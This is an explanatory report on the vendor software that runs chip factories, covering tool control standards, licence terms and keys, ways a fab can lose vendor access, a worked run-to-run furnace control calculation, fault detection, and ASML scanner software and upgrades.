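# Vendor software in chip factories: tool control, licensed features and factory automation

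## The software that runs a chip factory and how it is licensed

A chip factory, or fab, makes integrated circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It has hundreds of machines, which the industry calls tools. Lithography scanners project the circuit patterns, etchers remove material, deposition systems add it, and inspection tools look for defects. Every tool runs on software from its maker, and separate software coordinates the tools and tracks the wafers. Fabs own very little of this software and instead hold licences, which are permissions from the vendors to use it. Most licences limit the machine, the site or the period of use.

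A vendor can therefore affect a fab long after delivering a tool. It can stop sending updates or refuse to issue a licence key, the code or file that unlocks software or a hardware function. A government can force a vendor to do either, because some sales abroad need an export licence, which is a state's permission to send goods, software or technical help out of the country. A software licence does not replace an export licence. The harm depends on which program the fab loses. The programs are easiest to sort by following one batch of wafers through the fab.

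### The layers, in the order a batch meets them

The batch starts in the manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that tracks every batch and decides its next step and recipe. A recipe is the stored list of steps and settings (gas flows, temperature, power, time) that a tool uses to process a wafer. Sakamoto, in *Introduction to SEMI's Communication Standards*, counts more than 100 process steps for the transistors alone. *行業概覽*, the industry overview in a Chinese factory-software company's draft listing document for the Hong Kong exchange, puts the whole production route at several thousand steps in a fab that uses 300 mm wafers. The MES works alongside a planning program, which schedules production ahead of time, and a dispatcher, which assigns batches to tools from moment to moment.

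Toolmakers, independent software firms and fabs write MES software. In 2010, Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, launched an MES with built-in process control. According to PV Tech's *New Product* (2010), which covered the launch, many less automated factories at the time relied on networks they had developed internally.

A chip factory can barely move wafers without an MES. An engineer can carry a batch to a tool and start it by hand, as small laboratories do, but this quickly becomes unworkable when each wafer goes through thousands of steps and many batches are in progress at once. Sakamoto regards computers as the only way to run the steps without error or delay. *行業概覽* adds that any stoppage can mean heavy losses from scrapped wafers. The company behind that document sells MES software and has reason to stress the point, but it is well known that some steps must follow the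 previous one within hours, or the exposed surface degrades.

Once the MES has selected a tool, a material control system plans the wafers' route to it. In 300 mm fabs the wafers travel in a closed carrier, and because a full carrier is heavy, the industry designed these fabs around automatic transport. The transport software often comes from the MES vendor, in the same product family. Losing it disrupts production less than losing the MES, since staff can in principle push carriers to the tools on carts, though at a much lower rate.

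An equipment-integration program translates instructions from the manufacturing execution system (MES) into messages that a particular model of tool accepts, and passes the tool's data back. MES vendors, independent vendors and fabs all write such programs, and each tool model needs its own mapping. For example, under the *General Terms and Conditions* (2025) of PDF Solutions, an American seller of fab data and connectivity software, an order that names a tool model includes the mapping and driver software for that model only, and the fab pays separately for others. If a fab loses this software, its existing tools still work, but operators have to type in instructions at each one.

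The messages follow SECS/GEM, the industry's standard for how a factory's computers command a tool and receive its data. The chapter *message scenarios* in an anonymous online manual sets out their usual order. Before the exchange begins, the tool must be in its remote-control state, with the recipe loaded and wafers waiting at the load port. The alarm message in the last row below appears in *nspec secs gem documentation*, where the inspection-tool maker Nanotronics lists the messages its product supports. In the codes, S marks a family of messages and F marks the function within it.

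| Code | Direction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S2F41 | Factory to tool | Select this recipe |
| S2F42 | Tool to factory | Command accepted |
| S6F11 | Tool to factory | Event report: recipe selected |
| S6F12 | Factory to tool | Report received |
| S2F41 | Factory to tool | Start processing |
| S6F11 | Tool to factory | Event report: processing started, and later finished |
| S5F1 | Tool to factory | Alarm, for example chamber pressure out of range |

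If the link goes down, an operator can still process wafers from the tool's own panel. The MES no longer receives a record of what happened, so someone has to enter it afterwards.

A third company often writes the software for the tool's half of the link. AECCafe's *PDF Solutions to Acquire Smart Manufacturing and Factory Connectivity Expert Cimetrix* reported in 2020 that more than 150 equipment companies used Cimetrix products and shipped them inside their tools. A fab may therefore depend on a software vendor it never bought from directly.

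The tool controller sits behind the link and consists of the computers and vendor software that run hardware such as valves, robot arms, heaters and power supplies. The toolmaker supplies the controller, sometimes building it on a framework from a specialist such as the French firm Agileo Automation (2026). The tool can't process wafers without a working controller, because nothing else can run the hardware. A fab can't readily write a replacement. In its standard terms of sale, Applied Materials (2025) licenses its tool software only as object code, which machines can run but people can't easily read, and forbids customers to reverse engineer it where the law allows such a ban.

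The controller carries out the recipe. Fab engineers usually tune recipes to their own products, often from a starting point the toolmaker provides, and toolmakers sell help with this work. A 2007 contract between Intel and an equipment seller listed development, process qualification and continuous improvement among the seller's services. A tool needs a recipe to do useful work, but a stored recipe remains after the vendor's engineers leave. According to Cimetrix's *Industry News, Trends and Technology, and Standards Updates*, almost all fabs copy approved recipes from the tool to the factory's computers, and the tool must report any change an operator makes at its panel.

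After the step, a measuring tool checks some of the wafers. Advanced process control (APC) software uses the results for run-to-run control, which adjusts a recipe setting between wafers or batches to cancel the measured error. APC also includes fault detection, which monitors sensor readings for signs of trouble. Toolmakers, independent vendors and fabs all supply APC. Wafers still move without it, but they come out less uniform, and they get worse faster if the tool drifts faster.

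The last layer is vendor diagnostics. Production can continue without them until a fault appears that the fab's own technicians can't trace. Applied Materials calls its versions diagnostic modules, which are hardware or software that its engineers use to troubleshoot a tool on site or remotely. The company keeps title to them, may secure them with a password or a physical lock, by default reserves them for its own staff, and may remove them when the sales contract ends. Vendors also connect to tools over dedicated networks. In an announcement carried by SEMI, PDF Solutions described using its secureWISE network for remote support and maintenance of tools at a customer's fabs.

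### What the standards make interchangeable

SEMI, the industry association that publishes these standards, first issued the GEM standard (E30) in 1993. The current revision dates from July 2025, and anyone can buy it for 380 dollars. GEM specifies which messages a tool should use, when it should use them, and what should happen as a result. A companion standard, E5, defines the messages, and E37 defines how they are sent over an ordinary computer network. For 300 mm fabs, SEMI added standards for processing jobs (E40), carriers (E87), tracking individual wafers (E90) and jobs that cover whole carriers (E94). Cimetrix's *SEMI GEM300 Standards Overview* describes E37 as a requirement in all 300 mm fabs.

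The practical benefit of GEM goes mainly to the factory. Chatterjee notes in *Standards Made Simple #1* that GEM is an open standard, so anyone can develop the host software or the tool software. A fab can therefore change its MES or integration programs without getting permission from every toolmaker, and can add an etcher from a new supplier without creating a new protocol for it. Some adaptation is still needed because SEMI lets suppliers add their own messages, alarms and commands as long as these don't conflict with GEM. Much of the labour in connecting a tool goes into those additions.

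GEM is deliberately limited to a tool's behaviour as seen through the communications link. It leaves four things to the toolmaker.

Recipe contents matter most to a fab that wants to change suppliers. GEM standardises how recipes are transferred, either formatted, with the settings laid out, or unformatted, as a block. The anonymous manual's *Appendix A* lists the recipe body as binary data. A fab can therefore back up a recipe and restore it to the same model of tool, but it can't expect the file to run on another toolmaker's machine, or even to be fully readable outside the original toolmaker's editor.

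GEM also does not cover service modes, which are the screens and routines engineers use to calibrate and repair a tool, or control algorithms, the code that holds a plasma steady or keeps a wafer stage on target. The fab receives the control algorithms only as part of the compiled controller software.

Raw sensor data is a partial exception. A newer group of SEMI standards, called Equipment Data Acquisition or Interface A, gives fabs a separate channel for detailed, high-frequency data, so that collecting it doesn't interfere with commands. The toolmaker still has to build the channel and choose which signals it carries. Agileo Automation wrote in March 2026 that the most advanced fabs were coming to require Interface A, that the version called Freeze 2 was in wide use, and that SEMI expected to release the faster Freeze 3 in the middle of the year. Agileo sells an Interface A product, so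 it may slightly overstate the requirement.

A fab that loses its MES vendor can buy or write another MES, at great expense, and connect it to the same tools. The standards don't provide a comparable way to replace a lost tool controller.

### Four kinds of permission

The most common licence is a perpetual one for the software built into a tool. Applied Materials grants this licence unless the quotation sets a shorter term. The fab may use the software only with the product it came with, and any breach of the sales contract ends the licence automatically. KLA, an American maker of inspection and measurement tools, sets similar rules in its *Pre-Installed Software License Terms* (2019). The software may run only on the KLA hardware it came on, and the licence ends immediately if the customer violates a restriction.

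Applied Materials' terms describe no mechanism that would halt a tool when its licence automatically ends. A fab in breach would be using the software unlawfully, and the vendor could sue, but the tool might well keep running.

Toolmakers can use licence keys to enforce these limits technically. A toolmaker may sell an option, meaning a function or performance level that the buyer pays for separately, and enable it with a key. The hardware for it may already be in the tool. Under its licence policy, Cimetrix, a third-party supplier of connectivity software, ties each licence file to the MAC address of the tool's computer, a number that identifies its network card. The program checks the address against the licence file at installation and whenever it runs. PDF Solutions also uses small hardware keys called dongles. Where it supplies one, the licence covers whichever tool carries the dongle,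 and PDF Solutions keeps ownership of the device.

Software that runs on the fab's own servers more often comes with a term licence, which ends on a set date, or a subscription. Under KLA's *Standalone Software License Terms* (2019), a time-limited licence with no stated end date expires one year after delivery, and KLA may include license-management programs that enforce the licence's limits automatically. Customers may not move KLA's server software off the licensed premises, and by default the computers that connect to it must be within five miles. When a term licence from PDF Solutions ends, the customer must stop using the software immediately and delete its copies. PDF Solutions runs its hosted software on computers it manages, so the customer has no copy to delete. Applied Materials (2023) offers a broadly similar subscription for CloudSim, which customers use to prepare and configure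 the operation of an Applied tool, and may revoke the subscription if it terminates the agreement under the contract's terms.

Support contracts, the fourth form, cover future fixes, new versions and engineers' time. KLA's *Hardware Maintenance Terms* (2019) run for 12 months, don't renew automatically, and let either side leave on 90 days' notice. KLA distinguishes revisions, which correct problems, from upgrades, which add something, and may charge extra for upgrades. It has no duty to support an old version for more than 12 months after the next one appears, so a fab that declines updates eventually loses its right to support. Coverage varies by plan. One version of KLA's *Standard Services Offering* includes released software revisions and their installation by a KLA engineer, while under another KLA charges for both at hourly and materials rates.

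PDF Solutions charges customers who renew lapsed support all the unpaid fees plus a 33 percent surcharge on them. At 100,000 dollars a year, a customer would owe 266,000 dollars for two unpaid years. PDF Solutions may also refuse to renew lapsed support.

These are all standard terms, and big customers negotiate. Applied Materials lets a signed agreement override its standard terms, but for premium software and cloud services the agreement must name the product. The 2007 contract with Intel defined the seller's software as covering object code, source code or both, which is much more than Applied's standard terms offer. How far the largest fabs have reduced the restrictions through negotiation is mostly unknown, because such contracts rarely become public.

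The export clause probably matters most in a trade dispute. Under Applied Materials' terms, failure to obtain an export licence is not a breach of contract, and the company does not have to deliver the affected product. PDF Solutions owes no compensation if export law stops it from providing software or services. Under these terms, a fab that loses support for this reason has no claim against the vendor.

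### Five ways to lose access

Vendors and governments can cut a fab off in five ways. They differ in what happens to software that is already running.

1. **Updates stop.** The vendor sends no more fixes or new versions, and the installed version goes on working with whatever faults it has. There is an awkward exception. Under KLA's *Software Maintenance Terms* (2019), which cover separate fab software and not the programs inside tools, some versions that a customer received through a support contract switch off automatically when the contract ends. The fab would then have to go back to the copy it first bought, which KLA allows it to keep as a backup.

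2. **A term licence expires.** The program checks the date and stops. No one at the vendor has to act and the fab's computers need no outside connection, so isolating the network is no protection. In Cimetrix's system an expired timed licence leaves the product unable to run until Cimetrix sells or issues a new one. The damage depends on the layer: an expired analysis program inconveniences engineers, while an expired MES would halt most of the fab.

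3. **The vendor refuses a key for a new option or a replacement computer.** A refused option leaves the tool at its present performance. A refused replacement is worse, because tool computers fail. If a fab swaps the computer, or merely its network card, Cimetrix's software finds a mismatch, runs for a grace period of 30 days, and then locks. PDF Solutions' *Cimetrix License Agreement* (2025) entitles customers to a replacement file after a computer failure, through a website. Access to that website requires a current support contract, and customers without one have to write to the company and ask. Tools affected this way would drop out one at a time, as their computers wear out.

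4. **Vendor engineers stop helping with recipes.** Existing recipes still run. The fab loses the people who know how the tool behaves at other customers' sites and who would have helped bring up the next process, a loss that falls hardest on a new fab with few working recipes of its own. Contracts permit this quickly: Applied Materials may suspend its services immediately if a customer misses a payment.

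5. **Someone shuts off a running system.** Here the vendor, a parent company or an intruder acts on software that would otherwise have kept working. It takes a technical route as well as a motive. Hosted software provides one, since whoever manages the servers can close the account, and PDF Solutions reserves the right to suspend licences until a customer pays an overdue bill. For a program on the fab's own computers, a suspension on paper stops nothing unless the vendor can also reach the machine or has built in a key that needs renewing. Remote diagnostic connections do reach tools, but a connection that lets an engineer read a tool's data need not let anyone switch the tool off.

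## One deposition step with and without software support

The five losses harm a fab at very different speeds, as a calculation for a single process step illustrates. The step grows a film of silicon nitride, an insulator, in a batch furnace. *Advanced Process Control for Semiconductor Thermal Process* (Matsuda, Miyata and colleagues, 2002) gives the usual load of such a furnace as 100 to 150 wafers. The wafers stand in a heated quartz tube, where gases react on the hot surfaces and leave a solid film, a process called chemical vapour deposition (CVD). The target thickness is 100 nanometres (nm). The numbers in the worked example are plausible round figures and don't describe any particular furnace.

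### From a starting recipe to a locked one

The toolmaker's starting recipe gives a reasonable film on that model of furnace. It lists the temperature of each heating zone, the gas flows, the pressure, the deposition time, and the steps for heating up, purging and cooling. The fab still has to adapt it, partly because the pattern already on its wafers affects how the film grows.

Fab engineers therefore run designed experiments, changing several settings together in a planned pattern so that they can separate the effect of each in a limited number of runs. *Optimized Resistor Layer Photolithography Scheme with Dose Compensation for High Resistance Uniformity* (Chang, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes such experiments at the American chipmaker Skyworks on tantalum nitride resistors, whose resistance varied as the metal source in the deposition tool wore down. The team corrected for this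 partly in a different step, by adjusting the lithography exposure.

Experiments use up wafers and furnace time, and even a good recipe doesn't fully determine the result. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) analyses small-volume production of light sensors and finds that roughly half of the variance in the sensors' gain lies between process runs. The proportion could be quite different for a nitride furnace, but some variation between runs is normal and is the reason for having a controller.

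Once the engineers have a candidate recipe, they qualify it by running it many times, usually on every furnace that will use it, and checking thickness, uniformity, stray particles and the electrical behaviour of finished chips against limits. They then lock the version that passed, so operators can run it but not edit it. A later change to a setting such as the temperature means qualifying at least part of the recipe again. A fab that loses its vendors' engineers before this point, as the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua did in 2018, may own the tools but have no qualified recipe to run on them.

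The fab can edit most recipe settings, within limits that the toolmaker builds into the controller. Once the recipe is locked, one setting typically stays open for automatic correction, in this step the deposition time. *Empower R2R Controller Design and Implementation with Data Analytics* (Sun, 2020) shows how this works in software from Onto Innovation, an American maker of measuring tools and fab software. The fab stores the recipe as a template with a placeholder for the time, and the run-to-run controller fills in the time just before the recipe goes to the tool. Using a template also leaves the fab with far fewer recipes to manage.

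### How the controller cancels a drift

The furnace needs correcting because it changes with use. Ueda, Nakamura and colleagues (2015), in *Improvement of Thickness variation and Productivity in LP-CVD process by APC system*, explain why this happens in the nitride furnaces of a Toshiba memory fab. Film builds up on the tube wall as well as on the wafers, and the fab has to clean the wall before the film flakes. They think cleaning leaves tiny cracks in the quartz, which new film then fills, reducing the wall's surface area and changing the share of gas it takes up. The growth rate on the wafers therefore depends on how much film has accumulated since the last clean.

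A simple model covers this:

thickness = gain × setting + offset

The setting is the deposition time and the gain is 2 nm per minute, so 50 minutes give 100 nm when the offset is zero. A clean resets the offset to zero. The offset then falls by δ = 0.05 nm per run, so with the time fixed at 50 minutes, each batch is 0.05 nm thinner than the one before.

The controller has only an estimate of the offset. Before a run, it calculates the time that would hit the target if the estimate were right:

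setting = (target − estimated offset) ÷ gain

After the run, a measuring tool reports the thickness. The controller subtracts gain × setting from it to get the observed offset, and blends this into the estimate with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × observed offset

This is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA): each new run shrinks the influence of all earlier runs by the same factor.

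Now let e be the shortfall, the target minus the actual thickness. Putting the calculated setting into the model shows that e equals the estimated offset minus the true one. The update lowers the estimate by λe, while the drift lowers the true offset by δ. Hence

next e = e − λe + δ = (1 − λ)e + δ

The shortfall e stops changing when λe = δ, so it settles at δ/λ, which is about 0.17 nm for δ = 0.05 nm and λ = 0.3. Starting from zero, it reaches 97 percent of that value in ten runs, and from then on the controller lengthens the deposition by 1.5 seconds per run.

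A larger λ would shrink the steady error, down to 0.05 nm at λ = 1, but it would also increase random scatter in thickness. If every run also has its own random error, a controller with λ = 1 corrects in full for an error that won't recur, which makes the scatter 41 percent larger than with no controller. At λ = 0.3 the increase is about 8.5 percent. For the production data that Sun examined, the best weights with one control loop per tool and layer were between 0.1 and 0.5.

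Late measurements add to the error too. Each further run that starts before the thickness result arrives adds another δ to the steady error, so a lag of four runs would raise it from 0.17 to 0.37 nm. If the assumed gain is also wrong, a lag can make the corrections swing back and forth. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) studies this problem for lags that vary at random. It describes the EWMA and the double EWMA as two of the industry's most basic methods. The double version adds a second average, which tracks the drift and can remove the steady error, but it is more sensitive to noise.

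### From a ±2 nm tolerance to ±0.5 nm

Suppose first that the chip works with any film within 2 nm of the target thickness. Without correction after a clean, the error reaches that limit at run 40. If a controller has been running but stops, and the fab keeps its last setting, the error starts at 0.17 nm and passes the limit 37 runs later. An engineer who measures the film and resets the deposition time every 20 runs holds the error to about 1 nm, so manual correction is clumsy but adequate at this tolerance.

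The same furnace with a tolerance of 0.5 nm is a different matter.

| Situation | Error | Tolerance ±2 nm | Tolerance ±0.5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller running, λ = 0.3 | Settles near 0.17 nm | Within limits | Within limits |
| No correction after a clean | Grows 0.05 nm per run | At the limit at run 40 | At the limit at run 10 |
| Controller stops, last setting kept | Grows from 0.17 nm | Past the limit 37 runs later | Past the limit 7 runs later |
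| Manual reset every 20 runs | Up to 1 nm | Within limits | Too thin in the last 10 runs of every 20 |

The tolerance is four times tighter, but the time left after the controller stops is more than five times shorter because the steady error already takes up a third of the tolerance. Random scatter, which the table leaves out, would shorten it further. The choice of λ also matters more, because at λ = 0.1 the steady error alone would be 0.5 nm.

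A skilled engineer could do better than the last row. Aiming 0.5 nm too thick at each reset would keep the drift just inside the limits, but would leave no room for scatter. The engineer could also skip measurement and add 1.5 seconds per run on a schedule, which works only while the drift is steady. The drift in Toshiba's furnaces was not steady. Ueda and colleagues found that the growth rate followed a curve, and their system refits the curve's parameters after each thickness measurement.

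A tolerance of half a nanometre is not unusual. More than twenty years ago, Matsuda and colleagues, writing for a furnace maker, gave the example of a 100 nm film with limits of ±1 nm and an allowed difference of only ±0.5 nm between two heating zones. They reported that chipmakers already found it hard to make the adjustments this required without help.

### Fault detection on one sensor trace

Run-to-run control deals with slow change, but detecting a sticking valve or a leak requires fault detection. For example, the flow of one gas is set to 100 units for the 50 minutes of deposition. The tool logs the flow several times a second, and the resulting curve is called a trace. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Frontiers In Fault Detection And Classification*, early systems reduced each trace to its minimum, maximum and mean, and an engineer set an alarm threshold for each.

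Each number helps detect a different fault. If the valve sticks and the flow drops to 92 for three seconds, the mean over the whole deposition changes by less than 0.01, but the minimum is obviously wrong. If the flow sensor is slightly off and the true flow runs at 99.5 throughout, a second sensor or the chamber pressure may show a shifted mean while every minimum looks normal. Newer systems compare the whole curve with an envelope learned from good runs. INFICON's *SmartFDC Detects Anomalies in Chamber MFC Interaction and Backside He Flow* describes a system trained on 500 runs. The system repeatedly flagged the gas flow in one chamber, where the flow left its envelope whenever a neighbouring chamber's gas came on.

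Tight thresholds produce false alarms, and loose ones let bad wafers through. PDF Solutions estimates the cost of a false alarm by assuming five hours of tool time at 2,200 dollars an hour, two hours of an engineer's time at 150 dollars an hour and six test wafers at 250 dollars each. These add up to 12,800 dollars, slightly more than the company's own total. At two false alarms per tool per year, a fab with 2,000 tools would lose about 51 million dollars a year. The inputs are the company's assumptions, and it sells software to reduce these losses. It also says that tools depend on fault detection and classification (FDC) software: "if FDC is down, the tool is down". In the most advanced fabs, the software can also halt a tool in the middle of a run.

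Fault detection can't replace run-to-run control, because a furnace that deposits 0.05 nm less each run may still produce normal sensor traces. *Toward a robust approach to multivariate time series anomaly detection* (2025) proposes a newer method on the grounds that existing systems often miss subtle shifts within specification.

The two programs depend on each other. In Onto's system, fault detection stops the controller from adjusting to faulty runs. Suppose a fault makes one batch 3 nm thinner than usual and nothing filters it out. With λ = 0.3, the controller treats 0.9 nm of that as drift, and the next batch comes out about 0.7 nm too thick. That error is harmless if the tolerance is ±2 nm, but the batch would be scrapped if the tolerance is ±0.5 nm.

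### Evidence from production

Sun's study shows most clearly what run-to-run control might add to a deposition step. It used data from 679 past runs on two CVD tools, spanning four film layers and two months of production, to calculate the thicknesses a controller would have produced. It compared results by Cpk, the distance from the average thickness to the nearer tolerance limit divided by three standard deviations, so higher is better. With a separate control loop for each tool and layer, Cpk would have risen by 4 to 38 percent, depending on the layer. Onto Innovation (2020) gives the overall gain as 15 percent. Adding a correction for each product would have raised the gains to between 9 and 56 percent.

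These gains were simulated by a seller of the software, with λ tuned to give the best result. The study is more persuasive about a weakness in the product. When Sun tried the improved controller on newer production data, it performed worse as old products left the fab and new ones arrived, and recovered when the software recalculated the product corrections.

Real production figures are rarer and less detailed. Ueda and colleagues report that after Toshiba introduced automatic correction for furnaces that operators had previously adjusted by hand, thickness varied less from run to run and much less between furnaces. The defect rate also improved, and the fab could let more film build up between cleans, so the furnaces had more time for product. The paper includes no percentages in its text.

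The Korean memory maker SK hynix measures only a sample of its wafers, since measuring all of them would take too long. For the rest, it uses virtual metrology, which predicts a wafer's thickness from the tool's sensor readings. SK hynix (2024) reported more than 50 million virtual measurements since December 2022 and a 29 percent improvement in process variability. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0* places this result in thin-film deposition and attributes it to feeding the predictions into advanced process control (APC). Semiconductor Digest published an earlier figure of 21.5 percent. SK hynix has invested in the software's developer, and neither figure comes with a comparison group. The announcements also don't separate the effect of the new predictions from that of other changes in the fab over the same months.

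*Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) gives a clearer measure of how accurate such predictions are. Han, Lee and Ko used data from 804 production wafers from an Intel fab and selected 30 sensor parameters out of more than 1,000. They trained a neural network on 558 wafers and tested it on 126 from other batches. For one of the two film types, the network explained about 72 percent of the variance in thickness, against 71 percent for a much simpler network. Predictions this accurate could help a controller between measurements, but they leave more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, so a fab that lost its measuring tools couldn't rely on them alone.

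*Sensor-based anomaly detection deployed at scale in semiconductor manufacturing* (Gorman, 2025), a doctoral thesis sponsored by the disk-drive maker Seagate, describes the largest recent fault-detection deployment with published numbers. Gorman trained neural networks to reproduce normal sensor traces, so a trace that the network reproduces badly counts as an anomaly. The system ran 1,433 models over 274,277 process configurations at two wafer fabs, and a full pass took about 80 seconds. The median anomaly rate was 1.26 percent, which is low enough not to overwhelm engineers with alarms, but it doesn't measure how many alarms were real faults or how much scrap they prevented.

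### The furnace after each kind of loss

If updates stop, the error stays near 0.17 nm at first, then gradually grows as the fab introduces new products, as in Sun's replay. The fab can prevent much of this growth by recalculating the corrections from its own data. That requires engineers who understand the model, but it doesn't require a new version of the program.

If the term licence for the run-to-run software expires, film thickness starts to drift as shown in the table. At four runs a day, it stays within ±2 nm for about nine days and within ±0.5 nm for less than two, assuming someone saved the last setting. In a system that stores recipes as templates, an expired controller may leave the deposition time blank, and the furnace can't run until an engineer enters one. Thirty runs after a clean, entering the original 50 minutes would discard the accumulated correction and make the next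 film about 1.5 nm too thin, which fails the tighter tolerance. If the fault-detection licence expires, the fab has to either idle the furnace or run it without fault detection.

The fab could write a replacement, since the controller is only a few lines of arithmetic. Boyd and Banan (1995) adapted code from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their controller on a 486 personal computer at Delco Electronics, and improved thickness control in a high-volume deposition process nearly 1.8-fold. Managing many controllers is harder. With 10 machines, 200 products, 20 layers per product and two masks per layer, Sun's lithography example has 80,000 combinations. If each control loop ran four times a day and needed a manual reset every ten runs, even 1,000 loops would need 400 resets a day. A fab that can't manage this can clean its furnaces more often, which limits the drift but reduces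 output.

If the vendor refuses a license key for a thickness monitor built into the furnace, the fab must keep waiting for measurements made elsewhere, and each run of delay adds error. If the vendor refuses a key for a replacement computer, the harm depends on which computer failed. Losing a computer in the tool controller stops that furnace, while the others keep running with their own control loops. Losing the server that runs the run-to-run software ends run-to-run correction for every furnace it served at once.

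Without vendor support, the fab has no vendor engineers to help when a new quartz tube changes how the furnace behaves, or when the next product needs a film that nobody at the fab has grown. It may also lose help with testing. Applied Materials offers to test control software on a simulated copy of the customer's fab, ideally built from three years of the customer's data, before the software is used on real wafers. Without that service, the fab would have to test the software in production or build its own simulation. An experienced fab can do a good deal of this work itself, as the Toshiba engineers did when they worked out their own drift curve.

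A deliberate shutdown of the run-to-run software has the same effect on thickness as an expired licence, but the fab doesn't know the date in advance and may also lose the stored offsets. The fab's exposure depends on where the programs run. In an account published by SEMI, one fab runs third-party fault detection in its own data centre, with a separate copy for each critical tool, so its toolmakers don't host that software. If someone instead disables the tool controller 30 minutes into the deposition, the film is about 60 nm thick, and the fab may have to scrap all the wafers in the furnace.

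## ASML scanners: paid upgrades, controlled updates and reported remote shutdown

A fab would find a lithography scanner's software much harder to replace than the furnace's run-to-run controller. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced scanners, has spent about 30 years developing their control software, which now has millions of lines of code.

Governments have argued mainly over two kinds of ASML machine. Immersion DUV scanners print with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water and are the most advanced kind ASML has sold to China. EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength and prints finer patterns. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and the Dutch government doesn't let it sell them to China.

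### What the software does during an exposure

A scanner prints one layer of a chip at a time. The pattern sits on a plate called a reticle, and the machine projects a reduced image of it onto a small area of the wafer, known as a shot. The stage carrying the wafer then moves to the next shot. ASML (2011) rates one upgraded model at 200 wafers an hour, with 125 shots per wafer. That leaves 18 seconds per wafer and about 0.14 seconds per shot, including the moves between shots. The embedded software has to steer the stages at this pace and keep them within nanometres of the right position.

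Each layer also has to line up with the one beneath it, and tiny disturbances can cause misalignment, known as overlay error. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius. If a 300 mm wafer is 0.01°C warmer than when it received its last layer, a point at its edge, 150 mm from the centre, will have moved outwards by about 3.9 nm. For comparison, ASML (2015) put the overlay between two machines of its new immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, at about 2 nm.

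The scanner corrects for this before it exposes the wafer. A sensor reads alignment marks that earlier steps left on the surface, and the software compares their positions with where they should be. In the simplest version, it fits two equations to the marks:

error in x = a + m·x − r·y

error in y = b + m·y + r·x

Here a and b are shifts of the whole wafer, m is its expansion and r is its rotation in radians. Each mark gives two equations, so two marks would be enough to solve for the four unknowns. Reading more marks and taking the best fit reduces the influence of any damaged mark. For the warm wafer, m is 0.026 parts per million, so the scanner spaces its shots further apart by that fraction and enlarges the image to match. Production scanners use more elaborate models.

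Heat also distorts the lens and the reticle as light passes through them. ASML launched Reticle Control in 2011 to correct for the reticle's expansion. A sensor measures the temperature across the reticle throughout the reticle's first production batch, and the software predicts how far the reticle will expand at each exposure and adjusts the lens and stage to match. This is feed-forward control, which acts before an error appears, whereas the furnace controller had to wait for a thickness measurement. A second product, FlexWave, adjusts the light inside the lens to reduce the lens's own distortions and the effects of heating.

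Some error remains, so a separate tool measures the overlay on finished wafers. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes how the company's YieldStar measuring tools supply this data. Process-control software then calculates corrections for each exposure and sends them back to the scanner. This feedback loop works like the furnace's, but it corrects many settings instead of one. ASML says customers couldn't make features of 10 nm or smaller without its software. The company has an interest in saying so, but the warm-wafer example suggests the claim is broadly right.

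The remaining software helps maintain the machine. ASML sells programs that run outside the scanner and help customers calibrate it, evaluate it and diagnose faults. Its own support engineers also use diagnostic tools, and try to predict failures so that they can schedule repairs around production. ASML estimates that a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. Even at 1,000 euros a minute, one lost day would cost 1.44 million euros. Customers download some software tools and up-to-date manuals from an ASML portal called CustomerNet, so a fab that lost its account would lose access to them.

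The embedded software is the scanner's tool controller, so the machine can't print without it. If the fab lost only the overlay-control software, the scanner would keep printing, but its layers would align less and less accurately as conditions drifted.

### Upgrades for machines already in the fab

ASML earns a good deal of money from improving scanners it has already sold. Its product page for DUV machines says customers can use its System Node Enhancement Packages to upgrade any scanner on the NXT platform to the latest technology. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports that sales of services and field options reached 8.2 billion euros in 2025. That was a quarter of ASML's revenue, though it includes repairs and parts as well as upgrades. Demand has grown since. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Dassen puts revenue from installed machines at 3.3 billion euros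 for the quarter, 400 million more than forecast, mainly because customers bought more upgrades.

ASML's 2011 Performance Enhancement Package for the NXT:1950i immersion scanner raised its speed from 175 to 200 wafers an hour at 125 shots per wafer, saving about 2.6 seconds per wafer. Seven upgraded scanners could therefore do the work of eight without the upgrade. A fab that couldn't get the package would have needed an eighth scanner to match that output, but its existing seven would not have slowed down. The package combined hardware and software, and ASML didn't say how much each contributed.

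Most of the upgrades that ASML describes in any detail are mixtures of this kind.

| Upgrade | Stated effect | Software only? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance package for the NXT:1950i, 2011 | From 175 to 200 wafers an hour | No, hardware and software |
| Reticle Control, 2011 | Corrects for a warming reticle | No, needs a new sensor |
| NXT:1970Ci raised to NXT:1980Di performance, 2015 | 275 wafers an hour, 10 percent more | Probably not |
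| NXE:3800E raised to full specification, 2025 | From 195 to 220 wafers an hour | Probably not |
| Unnamed upgrades, 2021 | Quick increase in output | Yes |

The entry for the NXT:1970Ci is "probably not" because the NXT:1980Di's tighter performance came from new hardware as well as new calibrations, according to the trade notice *EUV Lithography System* (2015), which covers that machine despite its title. ASML promised that an upgrade in the fab would bring every NXT:1970Ci to the same level.

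The NXE:3800E is an EUV scanner. SemiWiki's *ASML delivers cutting edge new chipmaking tool* gives its initial speed as 195 wafers an hour, with a later upgrade to 220. ASML reached 220 in 2025 and began bringing machines already in customers' fabs up to the same specification. The full specification includes a stronger light source, a new wafer handler and faster stages. The early machines may already have had some of these, so it isn't clear how many new parts the upgrade involved.

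The best evidence for software-only upgrades comes from the 2021 chip shortage, when ASML's chief executive said customers were using software upgrades to add capacity as quickly as possible. ASML (2021) reported that revenue from installed machines rose from 1.06 to 1.24 billion euros in one quarter, and on its earnings call the company attributed the unexpectedly high figure to customers buying these upgrades earlier than planned. Those scanners must already have had the hardware to run faster. ASML named no products or prices and didn't say whether a licence key unlocked the extra speed.

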